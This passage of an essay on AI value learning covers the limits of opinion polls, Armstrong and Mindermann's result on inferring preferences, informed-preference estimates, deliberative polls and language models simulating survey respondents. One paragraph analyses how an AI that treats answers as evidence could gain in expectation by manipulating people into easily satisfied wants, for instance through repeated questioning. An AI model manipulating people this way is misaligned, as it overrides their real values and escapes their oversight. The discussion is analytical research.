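Weissberg, a political scientist, thinks polls are useless as policy advice even when respondents are wise and the sampling is perfect. He distinguishes wishes, such as a world without pollution, from preferences, which a government could in principle satisfy. Neither amounts to a policy choice, which requires paying for the policy, giving up other things and often settling for second best. Pollsters seldom mention taxes, and a respondent can ask for more of everything.

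Even when pollsters mention a price, they may overlook the total it implies. Gallup asked in 1992 whether people would pay an extra $200 to fight air pollution. Weissberg multiplied this by 114 million tax returns and got $22.8 billion, by his estimate enough to quadruple the Environmental Protection Agency's entire budget, which covers more than air pollution. In a survey of his own, interviewers reported that respondents commonly confused millions with billions. Pollsters could supply the missing figures, but Weissberg expects that improving polls enough would cost too much or wear out respondents.

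This is a strong objection to using answers as instructions, but value learning uses them as evidence of what people value. A wish for a world without pollution doesn't help a legislator with a budget, but it does reveal something people care about, and an AI could work out what clean air would cost. It couldn't learn from a list of wishes how much of one thing people would give up for another. An AI that knows only that people want both clean air and cheap electricity has no way to choose between them.

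In *Welfare Polls*, Adler (2006) defends surveys that ask people about well-being instead of policy. In one common format, contingent valuation, respondents say how much money something is worth to them. In another, they rate states of health on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). If someone rates a year of chronic pain at 0.7, the usual reading is that they consider ten such years worth seven healthy ones. In a third format, people report how happy or satisfied they are. Ms. A could answer any of these questions without knowing the federal budget.

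Adler attaches conditions to welfare polls. Respondents need enough information and undistorted preferences. They have to understand the question, make some mental effort, and think about well-being instead of what would be right for society. They also have to form a representative sample and answer truthfully, or at least in a way that correlates with the truth. Adler examines each obstacle and concludes that welfare polls can still be informative. The condition that respondents think only about well-being limits what such polls could contribute to an initial specification, because people also care about justice, other species and the distant future. A poll that asks them to set these concerns aside will measure only part of what they want.

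### One word for several values

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 responses to a question in PRISM, a survey of English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. The question asked respondents to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI language model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49% of responses, while most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter.

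Respondents who asked for truthfulness wanted different things. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinions, and some wanted the model to voice unpopular views. When experts agree and a minority dissents, a system that satisfied one of these groups would annoy another. Respondents also disagreed openly about how human a model should seem and how strict its safety restrictions should be. Many gave conditional answers, asking for one behaviour by default and another on request.

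The 49% figure needs careful interpretation. Respondents wrote about 40 words each, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the results as "top of mind" preferences, as Zaller and Feldman's account would predict. Failing to mention truthfulness probably didn't mean that a respondent favoured lies. The count also depends on who read the responses. A second researcher independently coded a tenth of them, and the two coders reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.49. Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely, so 0.49 is moderate. The coders quite often disagreed about which values a person had expressed, even after reading the same full response.

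AI researchers may not notice the problem if they never say what they mean by a value. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values. The papers relied heavily on preferences instead, often choices between two outputs. The reviewers' original checklist assumed that each paper would define values, so they had to add a question about whether it did. They also added a question about whether the researchers had consulted any people, since many had used language models in their place.

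Their way of choosing papers favours this result. They followed citations from four well-known works, all closely tied to training models on human feedback, which relies on preferences. If they had started from Yudkowsky's essay, their sample would presumably have included more discussion of what values are. Still, the papers they read were highly cited, and the substitution they describe is the step from "Ms. A said 'increase'" to "Ms. A values higher spending".

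### An answer as a definition and as evidence

A system can treat Ms. A's answer as the definition of what she wants or as evidence about it. If the answer is the definition, she wants an increase because she said so, and no fact about the budget could show that she was mistaken. If it is evidence, she might be wrong, and the system should estimate how likely she would have been to give that answer if she wanted an increase and if she didn't.

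Bayes' rule gives the calculation. Let H be the hypothesis that Ms. A, if she knew the true figure, would want the government to spend more than it does. Then

P(H | "increase") = P("increase" | H) × P(H) / P("increase")

Suppose that H starts with a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that people for whom H is true say "increase" 80% of the time, and people for whom it is false say so 40% of the time, out of ignorance or haste. Overall, "increase" then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, and

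P(H | "increase") = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67

Ms. A's answer has made H more likely, but there is still one chance in three that H is false. If a second pollster gets the same answer and the errors are independent, the probability of H rises to 0.8. But if Ms. A says "increase" both times because she believes the same wrong figure, the second answer adds almost no evidence. Similarly, a bigger sample averages out random errors but not an error that everyone shares.

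Asking Ms. A how much the government spends would help more. Suppose she says $100 billion. Among people who believe this, perhaps 80% say "increase" whether H is true or false. Her answer of "increase" is then no evidence about H, and the probability of H goes back to 0.5. A system that treated that answer as a definition would have had no reason to ask the second question.

Current practice mixes the two approaches. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's responses, and developers train a second model to predict which response people will prefer. They then train the first model to score well on those predictions. The comparisons begin as evidence, but during training a high score counts as success, even when the raters misunderstood the question.

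In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers a more elaborate definition. A machine-learning procedure would find the best overall fit to a large collection of statements about values and people's statements about which of these are reliable, and human values would be defined as whatever it produced. He thinks this definition is not completely useless but probably fails hideously in unusual cases. Saying that it fails implies some standard other than the output, so even here the answers seem to be evidence of something else.

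### The Armstrong and Mindermann result

The weak point of the calculation is the figures of 80% and 40%, which describe how people's answers go wrong. If someone swapped them, the same answer of "increase" would lower the probability of H to one in three. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't determine the right figures, however long we watch people.

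Write W for what a person wants, in the form of a score for every action in every situation. Write p for the person's planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all their biases and blunders. Together these produce the person's behaviour b:

p(W) = b

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an observer already knows b perfectly, so further watching would add nothing. The observer's task is to split b into p and W. For any W whatever, some planner yields b, because one can always choose a planner that produces b no matter what the person wants. Three of the possible splits are especially absurd:

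- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces b regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and never makes a mistake.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always picks the action they like least.

Preferring simple explanations favours these absurd pairs over a sensible account of a person. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the pair p and W. Running p on W gives b, so no pair can be much simpler than b. Each of the three absurd pairs adds only a few lines of code to b, so all three are about as simple as possible. A sensible account is longer because it also has to describe the person's biases in detail. For example, experimenters have found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for goods. A full account would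 have to specify how strong this effect is for each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible account from its mirror image, in which both the wants and the planner are reversed. The claims about the absurd pairs and the mirror image are theorems that hold for any reasonable programming language, but the claim that sensible accounts are longer rests on informal argument.

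An AI that knew only b could do great harm, because for any action it took, some W compatible with b would make that action at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

Answers are behaviour too, so the result covers them. Ms. A's "increase" is consistent with wanting more spending, with liking to say the word to pollsters, and with wanting less spending and always saying the opposite of what she means. Asking whether she was sincere produces another answer, which fits all three accounts equally well. *Normative assumptions* makes the same point about training a system to detect lies from examples that people have labelled, since the labels are also answers. If one person labels another's statements, the labeller's biases become the standard for judging the speaker.

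The same problem affects people's opinions about their own rationality. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky showed people a puzzle about choices between lotteries. The participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one side.

To make progress, someone has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are claims about which wants are likely, or about what counts as a mistake, that no observation of behaviour could establish. One candidate is that people who say they regret an action usually do. In an example from Armstrong, shoppers offer more for an item after hearing a large random number, which nearly everyone would call a bias. If they instead offer less because the seller has insulted them and everything they do will be broadcast to the world, most people would call this reasonable. Something other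 than the item changed the price in both cases, but people count the insult as relevant and the number as irrelevant because of what they already believe about what humans care about. The wording effects raise the same question. "Forbid" and "not allow" have the same legal effect, but forbidding sounds harsher, and somebody has to decide whether a respondent could reasonably care about that.

One objection is that people work out what others want all the time, and the others often confirm it. In *Is my result wrong?*, Armstrong answers that evolution has given humans similar mental equipment for interpreting one another, so two observers who watch the same person start from similar assumptions and reach similar conclusions. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) goes further and says that an agent's preferences are not a fact about the agent, only an interpretation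 that observers choose to make. The theorem doesn't require this, since it is compatible with Ms. A having real preferences that her behaviour is not enough to reveal.

The result is less damaging for surveys than it sounds. A survey researcher can exclude the absurd accounts by assuming that people mostly mean what they say and usually know whether they are in pain, and few people would object to either assumption. But polling cannot settle contested assumptions, such as whether a hatred that someone openly admits to is part of what they want or a flaw in their planner.

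Giving the task to a powerful AI carries a further danger, even if the AI treats answers purely as evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann show that such an AI may gain by changing people. Suppose that leaving people alone is worth 50 points out of a possible 100, and that the AI could instead manipulate them into wanting something very easy to provide. The AI assigns a 99% probability to the new wants not being what people really want, in which case manipulation does little harm and the value is 49.9. It assigns a 1% probability to the new wants being genuine, in which case it can satisfy them completely and score 100. The expected value of manipulation is 0.99 × 49.9 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 50.4, which is more than 50, so the AI manipulates them. Repeated questioning could be one way to do this.

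### One-step hypotheticals

Armstrong has suggested a way to get more from people's judgements while changing them as little as possible. He observes that people have very few of their preferences in mind at any moment. Someone absorbed in writing a letter isn't thinking about politics or music, but a question would immediately bring their opinions to mind. He calls such a brief prompt a hypothetical. It could be a friend's question, an email, or something on a television in the background. The prompt makes the person picture a situation and judge one version of it better than another.

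The AI would then estimate how the person would react to each of an enormous number of possible prompts over, say, the coming week, without actually asking them all. Each prompt must be short, and the AI must treat it as the first of the week, so that no other prompt has already influenced the person. If a prompt raises an issue that is new to the person, Armstrong calls it a one-step hypothetical. An example is whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a living tribe. He regards this as the smallest possible step of extrapolation, since the AI estimates what people would think of a new problem without making them any wiser.

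An ordinary questionnaire collects a few of these reactions, but strictly speaking only the first question meets his condition. By the second, the respondent has already thought about the first, as the poll about communist reporters illustrates. Researchers can shuffle the order so that every question comes first for somebody, but they can't get more than one first reaction from the same person on the same day.

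The proposal fixes one defect of surveys, that nobody can write a question for every outcome that matters, but it leaves others in place. Nobody could check most of the AI's estimates, because that would mean asking the questions. Armstrong also expects different phrasings to bring out contradictory judgements, more often on unfamiliar issues than on familiar ones. He thinks the hypotheticals would partly reveal preferences people already had and partly force them to make up their minds on the spot. He doesn't regard the answers as random, so the pattern of contradictions is informative. But someone still has to decide which phrasing should count when "forbid" and "not allow" give different results, and that takes a normative assumption. Ms. A's mistake would also remain unless a prompt happened to mention the budget.

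### Choices, prices, brains and text

The critic in the LessWrong exchange preferred brain scans and well-designed markets to interviews. Vallinder, in *Preferences*, an outline for a thesis on extrapolating what people want, also lists neuroscience as a source, along with the choices that economists study. The text that language models learn from is another. The main differences are these:

| Source | What it captures | What it misses | What one has to assume |
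|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | Opinions on things a person has never faced, and their reasons if the interviewer asks | Costs and trade-offs, unless the question includes them | People understand the question and mostly mean what they say |
| Observed choices | Trade-offs people make when they bear the cost | Options they never had and wants they failed to act on | People choose fairly rationally, given what they know |
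| Market prices | What many people will give up for something, in one figure | Things nobody sells, and the wants of people without money | Willingness to pay reflects how much someone cares |
| Brain data | Part of the process behind a choice | What the activity means, unless researchers have a key | Researchers have matched the activity to the right wants and beliefs |
| Written text | Judgements and reasons about a vast range of situations | People who write little, and whatever writers leave unsaid | Writers would stand by what they wrote |

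Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than words, because choosing means giving something up. But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, failing to reach a goal does not prove that a person wanted to fail. A common way to allow for mistakes is to assume that people choose each option with a probability proportional to eᵛ, where v is its value to them. If one option is worth 2 and another 1, they pick the better one about 73% of the time. This model handles random slips well, but it does badly with mistakes that someone makes every day. Under it, a smoker who means to quit but buys a packet each morning looks like someone who strongly wants to smoke. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the broader assumptions behind such methods, including that preferences adequately represent human values.

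Markets combine many choices, and they make people weigh one thing against another, which Weissberg's respondents never had to do. They also give more weight to the rich. If two patients need the last dose of a drug equally badly, the price will reflect what the wealthier one can pay. Many things people care about have no market. Environmental economists invented contingent valuation surveys in the 1960s, and researchers now use them to value things as different as scenery and the risk of death. Adler argues that governments have good reason to use such surveys rather than rely on behaviour alone. The critic may have had a purpose-built market in mind, perhaps one where traders bet on what people would want after learning more, but gave no details. Such a market would need some way to settle the bets, and the obvious one is to inform some people and then ask them.

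Brain data could in principle distinguish between motives that produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds a very strong hand, three kings and two tens. Only one hand would let Bob beat her, but he is betting very confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. She may want the money and believe from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and believe from his manner that he has the better hand. These opposite motives lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

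That works only if the parts of the program with names like "cards" and "behaviour" really stand for those things, and brains have no such labels. The forum post *a test for those who propose to “extract” or “extrapolate” our preferences* objects that a purely physical description of the world contains no preferences, so finding them there always requires interpretation. In practice, researchers will have to compare scans with what people choose or say to learn which pattern of activity goes with wanting something. Brain scans would then have some of the same errors as the interviews they were supposed to replace, though they might still expose a motive that a person was hiding or had not noticed.

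Text covers the widest range of situations, including ones that no survey designer would think of, and writers often give their reasons. A language model first learns to predict such text, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that it picks up the biases of its sources. The sources also include advertisements, satire and speeches by fictional villains. A model that can describe what people value may be a good source of hypotheses about Ms. A, but other people wrote most of what it learned from, so its guesses about her would need checking against her own answers.

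Using several sources together helps most when their errors have different causes. If a woman says she cares about her health, pays for regular check-ups and writes to her sister about diets, a single misunderstanding is unlikely to explain all three. When sources conflict, somebody has to decide which to believe. A smoker may tell every interviewer that he wants to quit and still keep buying cigarettes. Most people would believe him, because they know what it is like to give in to a craving, but they would probably doubt someone who claimed to love opera and never went.

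## Estimating informed opinion from survey data

Ms. A asked for more health spending because she believed that Washington spent less than a third of the actual amount. The surest way to find out what she would say if she knew the right figure is to tell her and ask again. Nobody can do that for a whole population on every issue, so political scientists have looked for ways to estimate the answer. They mostly wanted to know how much public ignorance affects elections, but estimating what people would say if they knew more is also a limited form of extrapolation.

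### Setting everyone's knowledge to the maximum

Larry Bartels, Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, and Scott Althaus developed a way of making such estimates from ordinary American surveys. Althaus's book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003) quotes Jane Mansbridge's definition of people's interests as the preferences they would have with perfect information, including what they would learn by living through the results of each choice. No survey comes close to that, so the method uses the score on a short political quiz as a stand-in. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, sets out the steps:

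1. Ask people for their opinions on policy, and record their age, income, education, religion, party and so on.
2. Give them a quiz on matters such as who holds which office, which party controls Congress and whether the deficit has grown.
3. Fit a formula that predicts each person's chance of supporting a policy from their quiz score and their other characteristics.
4. Raise everyone's score to the maximum, leave everything else about them as it was, and read off the new chances.
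5. Average these over the whole sample.

Take an invented survey with two groups. Group A makes up 60% of respondents, and 40% of them support a certain policy, however much they know. Group B makes up the other 40%. Three quarters of Group B are poorly informed and support the policy at a rate of 80%, while the remaining quarter are well informed and support it at 40%. Support in Group B as a whole is therefore 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%, and raw support in the survey is

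0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 70% = 52%

Now let g be 0 for someone in Group A and 1 for someone in Group B, and let k be 0 for a poorly informed person and 1 for a well-informed one. This formula fits all the figures:

P(support) = 0.4 + 0.4g − 0.4gk

Setting k to 1 for everybody gives 40% in both groups, so estimated informed support is 40%, which turns a narrow majority into a clear minority. The last term is an interaction, which allows knowledge to matter in one group and not in the other. Without it, knowledge would have the same effect on everyone in the formula. If both groups contained well-informed and poorly informed people, the estimate of informed support would then be too low in Group A and too high in Group B. Real studies use many more characteristics and a curve that keeps every prediction between 0 and 1.

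Counting only the well-informed respondents would be simpler, but it would give more weight to groups with a larger share of well-informed people. Suppose that 60% of Group A supports the policy and that half of the group is well informed. Three quarters of all well-informed respondents then belong to Group A, and average support among them is 55%. The formula weights each group by its true size and gives 52%. Pollsters have sometimes used hard questions to filter out uninformed respondents. Althaus objects that the people excluded come mainly from particular demographic groups, whose needs and values are then missing from the results.

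### How far opinion moves

The estimates differed from the raw results by an average of 6.5 percentage points across the American policy questions Althaus examined. The average change for an individual was larger, at 12.8 points, because individual changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the overall results. Informed opinion was less conservative on social, environmental and equal-rights issues but more conservative on morality and the limits of government. The correction changed the collective preference on nearly half of the governance questions.

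The shifts in elections are usually smaller. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Political Knowledge* collects several estimates. Bartels calculated that Democrats did almost two points better in American presidential elections, and incumbents almost five points better, than they would have with fully informed voters. André Blais and colleagues simulated six Canadian elections, found an average shift of 2.3 points and thought that one result would probably have changed. In the six Swedish elections Henrik Oscarsson studied, parties of the right gained an average of 2.7 points, and two results would probably have changed. Yosef Bhatti found an average shift of 3.5 points in European Parliament elections in three countries, with shifts of more than ten points in two cases.

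Ahlstrom-Vij has also applied the method to Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. In a survey of 2,194 people that included six knowledge questions, the method raised estimated support for remaining from 49.4% to 54.5%. A second estimate, from a panel of more than 30,000 people and a four-question quiz, put the shift at 4.3 points. Remain received 48.1% of the vote, so a shift of either size would have reversed the result.

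A small shift does not necessarily mean that people already know enough. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Do We Live in a "Post-Truth" Era?* reports that the estimated shifts in American opinion on immigration, same-sex adoption and gun laws shrank between 2004 and 2016. Perhaps less-informed people had found reliable shortcuts to the opinions they would have reached with more knowledge. But the shifts would also shrink if facts had stopped influencing anyone's opinion, which was the possibility the study tested.

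### What the quiz stands for

Someone could name every Supreme Court justice and still be wrong about the health budget. The political scientist Arthur Lupia calls political knowledge quizzes elitist because they test what academics, journalists and political insiders care about without showing that it helps anyone vote well. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that a correct answer is like a medical symptom. It indicates that a person probably knows a great deal else about politics, even if nobody needs that particular fact. Delli Carpini and Keeter found that five questions measure political knowledge about as well as a longer test.

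The reply is a convincing defence of the quiz as a way to identify people who follow politics, but it makes the fourth step harder to interpret. Memorising six answers would not make Ms. A well informed, so raising her score to the maximum has to represent everything that usually comes with a high score, such as years of reading the news and talking to others who do. The estimate is of her opinion after all of that, and it doesn't show which fact changed her mind. A designer who cared about health spending would do better to ask about the budget in the quiz.

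Another limit is that the method can only assign Ms. A opinions that well-informed people like her already hold. If a hundred people were asked which box they wanted, and none of them knew where the diamond was, adjusting their scores could not change Fred's answer to box B. "Fully informed" in these studies means about as well informed as the best-informed respondents, which falls far short of Mansbridge's definition.

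Researchers also have to choose which characteristics to hold fixed. If they held nothing fixed, they would apply one average effect to everyone and learn little about Ms. A, but if they held all her attitudes fixed, knowledge could not change her opinion. Althaus holds fixed characteristics such as her income, race, religion and party. Authoritarian dispositions predict political opinions very well, but Ahlstrom-Vij argues against holding them fixed, because learning more at an early age might affect whether they develop. He adds that holding income and race fixed preserves a kind of knowledge that no quiz tests, such as knowing what it is like to go hungry. This is plausible on average, but income is only a rough guide to who has been hungry.

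### Why some people know more than others

Suppose that the well-informed quarter of Group B are people who enjoy political argument, and that 40% of people with this temperament would support the policy even if they were uninformed. Suppose also that informing the rest of Group B would change nobody's mind. Support would then stay at 52% if everyone were informed, but the formula would still give 40% because the survey data would be the same as before.

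Ingham and Wiens make this objection in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* (epistocracy is rule by the knowledgeable). They compare political knowledge with statins, which reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have more heart disease than people who don't, because they were at higher risk already. Holding demographic characteristics fixed doesn't solve the problem. Among people of the same age, income and education, something must explain why some get perfect scores and others don't. It might be ambition, intelligence, personality, or a taste for facts that confirm their prejudices, and any of these could influence their opinions directly. Ingham and Wiens are mainly concerned with whether simulated voters would choose correctly, but the same problem affects estimates of what the real voters would choose.

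One way to reduce the problem is to follow the same people over time. In *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, Sekhon matched people who were alike at the start of an election campaign and compared those who became better informed with those who did not. In the United States, the two groups' voting intentions differed in September, but the difference was no longer statistically significant by election day in November. In Mexico's 2000 election, it persisted. Sekhon thinks that parties, polls and interest groups in established democracies give inattentive voters enough cues to vote as attentive voters do. Other attempts to remove this bias often reduce the estimated effect of information to between a half and a quarter of its former size.

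If the true effect in the invented case were half the formula's estimate, informed support would be 46%, and if it were a quarter, 49%. Support would still fall below a majority, but the estimate would depend on a correction that can't be calculated from the original survey.

Ahlstrom-Vij answers the objection by arguing that if a critic names a missing characteristic, researchers should measure it and build a better model. Ahlstrom-Vij adds that a critic who says only that some unknown bias might remain is asking for certainty, which no electoral system could provide, since ordinary elections also misrepresent the public in unknown ways. Gibbons, in *Are there demographic objections to democracy?*, similarly argues that the reasoning behind the objection applies to democracy.

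This answer may be good enough for deciding whether a system of government is legitimate, but an initial specification has to be accurate, and the errors in elections don't make the errors in an estimate any smaller. Ingham and Wiens also ask only for an explanation of why some people know more than others and a reason to think that the cause doesn't affect opinion in some other way, which is less than certainty.

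Partisanship probably affects both what people know about politics and what opinions they hold. John Zaller found that well-informed people have the most ideologically consistent opinions, and Michael Hannon suggests that strong partisans both learn more about politics and reason in more biased ways. If so, raising a respondent's quiz score in a statistical model may predict the opinions of a more partisan respondent. Ahlstrom-Vij interprets Zaller's finding more favourably, as a division of labour in which informed people are better at finding politicians and commentators who share their values. Both explanations predict the same pattern in survey data.

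Sekhon distinguishes asking how Jane would have voted if she had known more from asking who would have won if everyone had known more. The first question assumes the rest of Jane's society stays the same. In the second, parties, newspapers and candidates would all behave differently towards an informed public, and Sekhon doesn't know how to answer it from data. An informed-preference estimate answers something like the first question for each respondent and adds up the results, so even a perfect correction would leave the second question unanswered.

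### Informing a real sample

A deliberative poll avoids some of these problems by giving people information and seeing how they respond. Fishkin, in *Deliberative polling*, presents it as a way to explore how the opinions of a random sample would change if people were more informed. MacDonald, Fishkin and Witzel (2014), in *Citizen Voice in a Globalized World*, argue that ordinary methods fail either because the sample is unrepresentative or because the respondents have not thought about the question. The first problem arose when *TIME* magazine invited votes for the most important people of the twentieth century, and a campaign in Turkey put Kemal Atatürk ahead in every category, including artists and entertainers. The second arose when researchers in Cincinnati asked Americans about the fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975, and about a third gave an opinion.

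In a deliberative poll, organisers draw a random sample of the public and give it a questionnaire. Those who agree to take part receive briefing material with arguments on several sides. They then meet, usually for a weekend, to discuss the issues in small groups with a moderator and question experts who disagree with one another. At the end they answer the questionnaire again. In better-designed polls, organisers also question a control group that does not attend.

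*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the largest deliberative polls, held near Dallas in September 2019. Over a long weekend, 523 registered American voters discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy, while 844 others served as a control group. Support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 66% to 34% among Republicans, and support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62% to 21% among Democrats. These changes are several times larger than the average shift in the statistical estimates, but they are among the most striking results, and each covers only one party.

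The control group makes it unlikely that news events caused the changes, but it can't show which part of the weekend did. Participants read, listened to experts, met people unlike themselves and received a lot of friendly attention, all of which might influence their answers. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) followed an Australian citizens' jury on the future of a road through a rainforest, and found that most of the change came while the jurors were learning about the issue, before their formal discussions. The jury had only a dozen members, so this evidence is suggestive at best. The cause matters for value learning because a change that came from learning a new fact is more plausibly part of someone's volition than one that came from wanting to please new acquaintances.

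Discussion can make people's opinions more extreme. In a Colorado experiment reported in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007), groups of like-minded people discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions. Liberal groups became more liberal and conservative groups more conservative, with less disagreement inside each group. Deliberative polls try to prevent this by mixing people of different opinions and using moderators, apparently with some success. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) examined small groups in 21 deliberative polls and found no strong or regular tendency for them to become more extreme, to converge, or to move towards the opinions of their more privileged members.

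The organisers have more influence than any participant, since they choose the questions, the briefing and the experts. An advisory board drawn from several sides can keep out obvious bias, but the briefing will still tend to cover the arguments that board members already regard as respectable. In the United States in 1800, for example, a carefully balanced briefing on slavery might have given half its pages to slaveholders' arguments.

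Althaus has a different objection, that a weekend is too short. He argues that being informed includes habits of thought and background knowledge that affect how a person takes in anything new, and that nobody acquires these in two days. The statistical method therefore estimates what Ms. A would think if she had followed politics for years, while the deliberative poll estimates what she would think after a weekend on the health budget.

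Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared the two approaches on the same respondents. Both showed that political awareness strongly affects opinion on a range of prominent issues. Because the methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is useful evidence against the view that shortcuts make knowledge unnecessary. It is weaker support for any particular estimate, since two methods can agree that knowledge matters and still disagree about what an informed public would want.

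### Language models in place of respondents

A deliberative poll is expensive and covers only a few issues. Researchers have begun to ask whether a language model could simulate the participants, which would make it cheap to ask any number of simulated people any number of questions.

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their opinions on social issues. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer as that person. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, these agents matched about 69% of the participants' answers. The participants repeated only about 81% of their own answers when asked again two weeks later, so the agents did about 85% as well as the participants themselves. Agents given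 only demographic facts reached about 71% on the same scale, which suggests that the interviews added a lot.

Later tests have been less encouraging about predicting individuals' answers. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulated copies of American survey respondents from their answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then compared the copies with the real people in 19 new studies. The copies' answers were about 75% accurate, but their correlation with the real answers was only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Both figures can be true because a model can be accurate without distinguishing between people. If 75 people in 100 agree with a statement, a model that predicts everyone will agree is right 75% of the time but can't identify who disagrees. Copies built only from demographic information were just as accurate,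 though the detailed records improved the correlation. The copies performed worse on political questions than on social ones, and worse for people with less education and lower incomes.

That last pattern is a problem for anyone who wants to correct for unequal knowledge, because the simulation is least reliable for the people whose answers need the most correction. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) reports a related fault. Models asked to answer as members of particular groups often gave answers that resembled what outsiders imagine such people would say, and their answers varied less than those of real members.

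Predicting the opinions of groups seems to be easier. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, trained models on more than 3,000 survey questions, with the results broken down by subgroup. This reduced the gap between predicted and real distributions by up to 46% compared with earlier methods. Such a model could estimate how groups would answer a question missing from a survey, as long as the question was similar enough to the ones it was trained on.

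These tests measure how well a model reproduces what people say now. A perfect copy of Ms. A would ask for more health spending, and a perfect copy of Fred would ask for box A. To extrapolate, someone would have to tell the copy the true figure and trust its reaction. The closest evidence comes from predictions of experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, many of which tested how a message changed people's opinions. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85. This result concerns the average effects of brief messages, so it doesn't show that a model can tell which individuals will change their minds, or what they would think after a year of study.

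Newer models may well imitate people better, but that alone would not show whether they can predict a change of mind. Testing that requires a comparison with people who have learned something. Fishkin's polls already contain suitable data. A researcher could give a model the participants' first questionnaires and the briefing material, and have it predict their final answers. To be worth using, the model would have to predict better than two simple rules: that nobody changes their mind, and that everybody in a party moves by the same amount.

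### Extending deliberation by model

In *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, suggested that language models could extend real deliberations to many more questions. He presented this as a step towards coherent extrapolated volition. Small groups of people would deliberate on questions of value, with AI assistants to help them find facts and arguments. Developers would record the discussions and decisions and train a language model to imitate them. When an AI system faced a new question of value, the model would simulate a discussion of it among a varied group of people, and the system would use the result.

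If the training examples were recordings of people reasoning and changing their minds, programmers would not have to write down what counts as a good argument. The recordings would also provide evidence of how people revise what they want, which is much closer to the procedure an extrapolation needs than survey data about what they want.

The model would also learn the faults of the recordings. If participants deferred to the most fluent speaker, simulated participants would do the same in thousands of discussions. It's hard to check a simulated answer on a question that no real group has discussed, but developers could audit the system by giving real groups a random sample of the questions. Suppose the model had answered 10,000 questions, and real groups agreed with it on 90 of the 100 in the audit. The true rate of agreement would probably be between 83% and 95%. Real people would therefore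 probably reject between about 500 and 1,700 of the answers, and the audit wouldn't reveal which ones.

Such an audit also treats the real group's decision as correct. It could show that the simulation matched what the group decided after a weekend of discussion, which is a much lower standard than matching what people would want after thinking for as long as they wished.

### How much of CEV's extrapolation this covers

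The methods meet Yudkowsky's first four conditions to very different degrees:

| Condition | Informed-preference estimates | Deliberative polls | Simulated respondents and deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Up to the level of the best-informed respondents | What the briefing and experts supply | What the developers supply, if the model predicts the reaction correctly |
| Thought faster | Only so far as high scorers have also thought more | A few days of attention | Longer in principle, with no real person to check against |
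| Were more the people they wished they were | Hardly at all, since other traits stay fixed | Only as a side effect | Only if someone records what people wish to become |
| Had grown up farther together | No, since each person changes alone | A weekend with strangers | An imitation of such a weekend |

More knowledge is the condition where researchers have made real progress. For a mistake like Ms. A's, where many other people know the figure she lacks, any of the methods might give a fair idea of what she would say if she knew it. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks the result would have a good claim to be what she wanted all along. He imagines someone who supports cutting immigration only because they wrongly believe it will help the economy. After learning the truth, they would regret their earlier choice in a way they would not regret a stranger's, because they had acted against their own preference.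 The argument is similar to Yudkowsky's remark that Fred will predictably wish he had chosen differently.

Estimating informed opinion works less well when learning changes what someone cares about. A man might study farming to buy cheaper meat and end up a vegetarian. He may not regret his earlier meals, and feel only that he used to be a different sort of person. Vallinder lists this among the problems for any theory of informed preferences, because it is unclear in what sense these are the same preferences the person had before. The statistical method can't resolve this, since it compares different people instead of following one person through the change. A deliberative poll at least questions the same people before and after, and the organisers can ask them whether they regard the change as an improvement.

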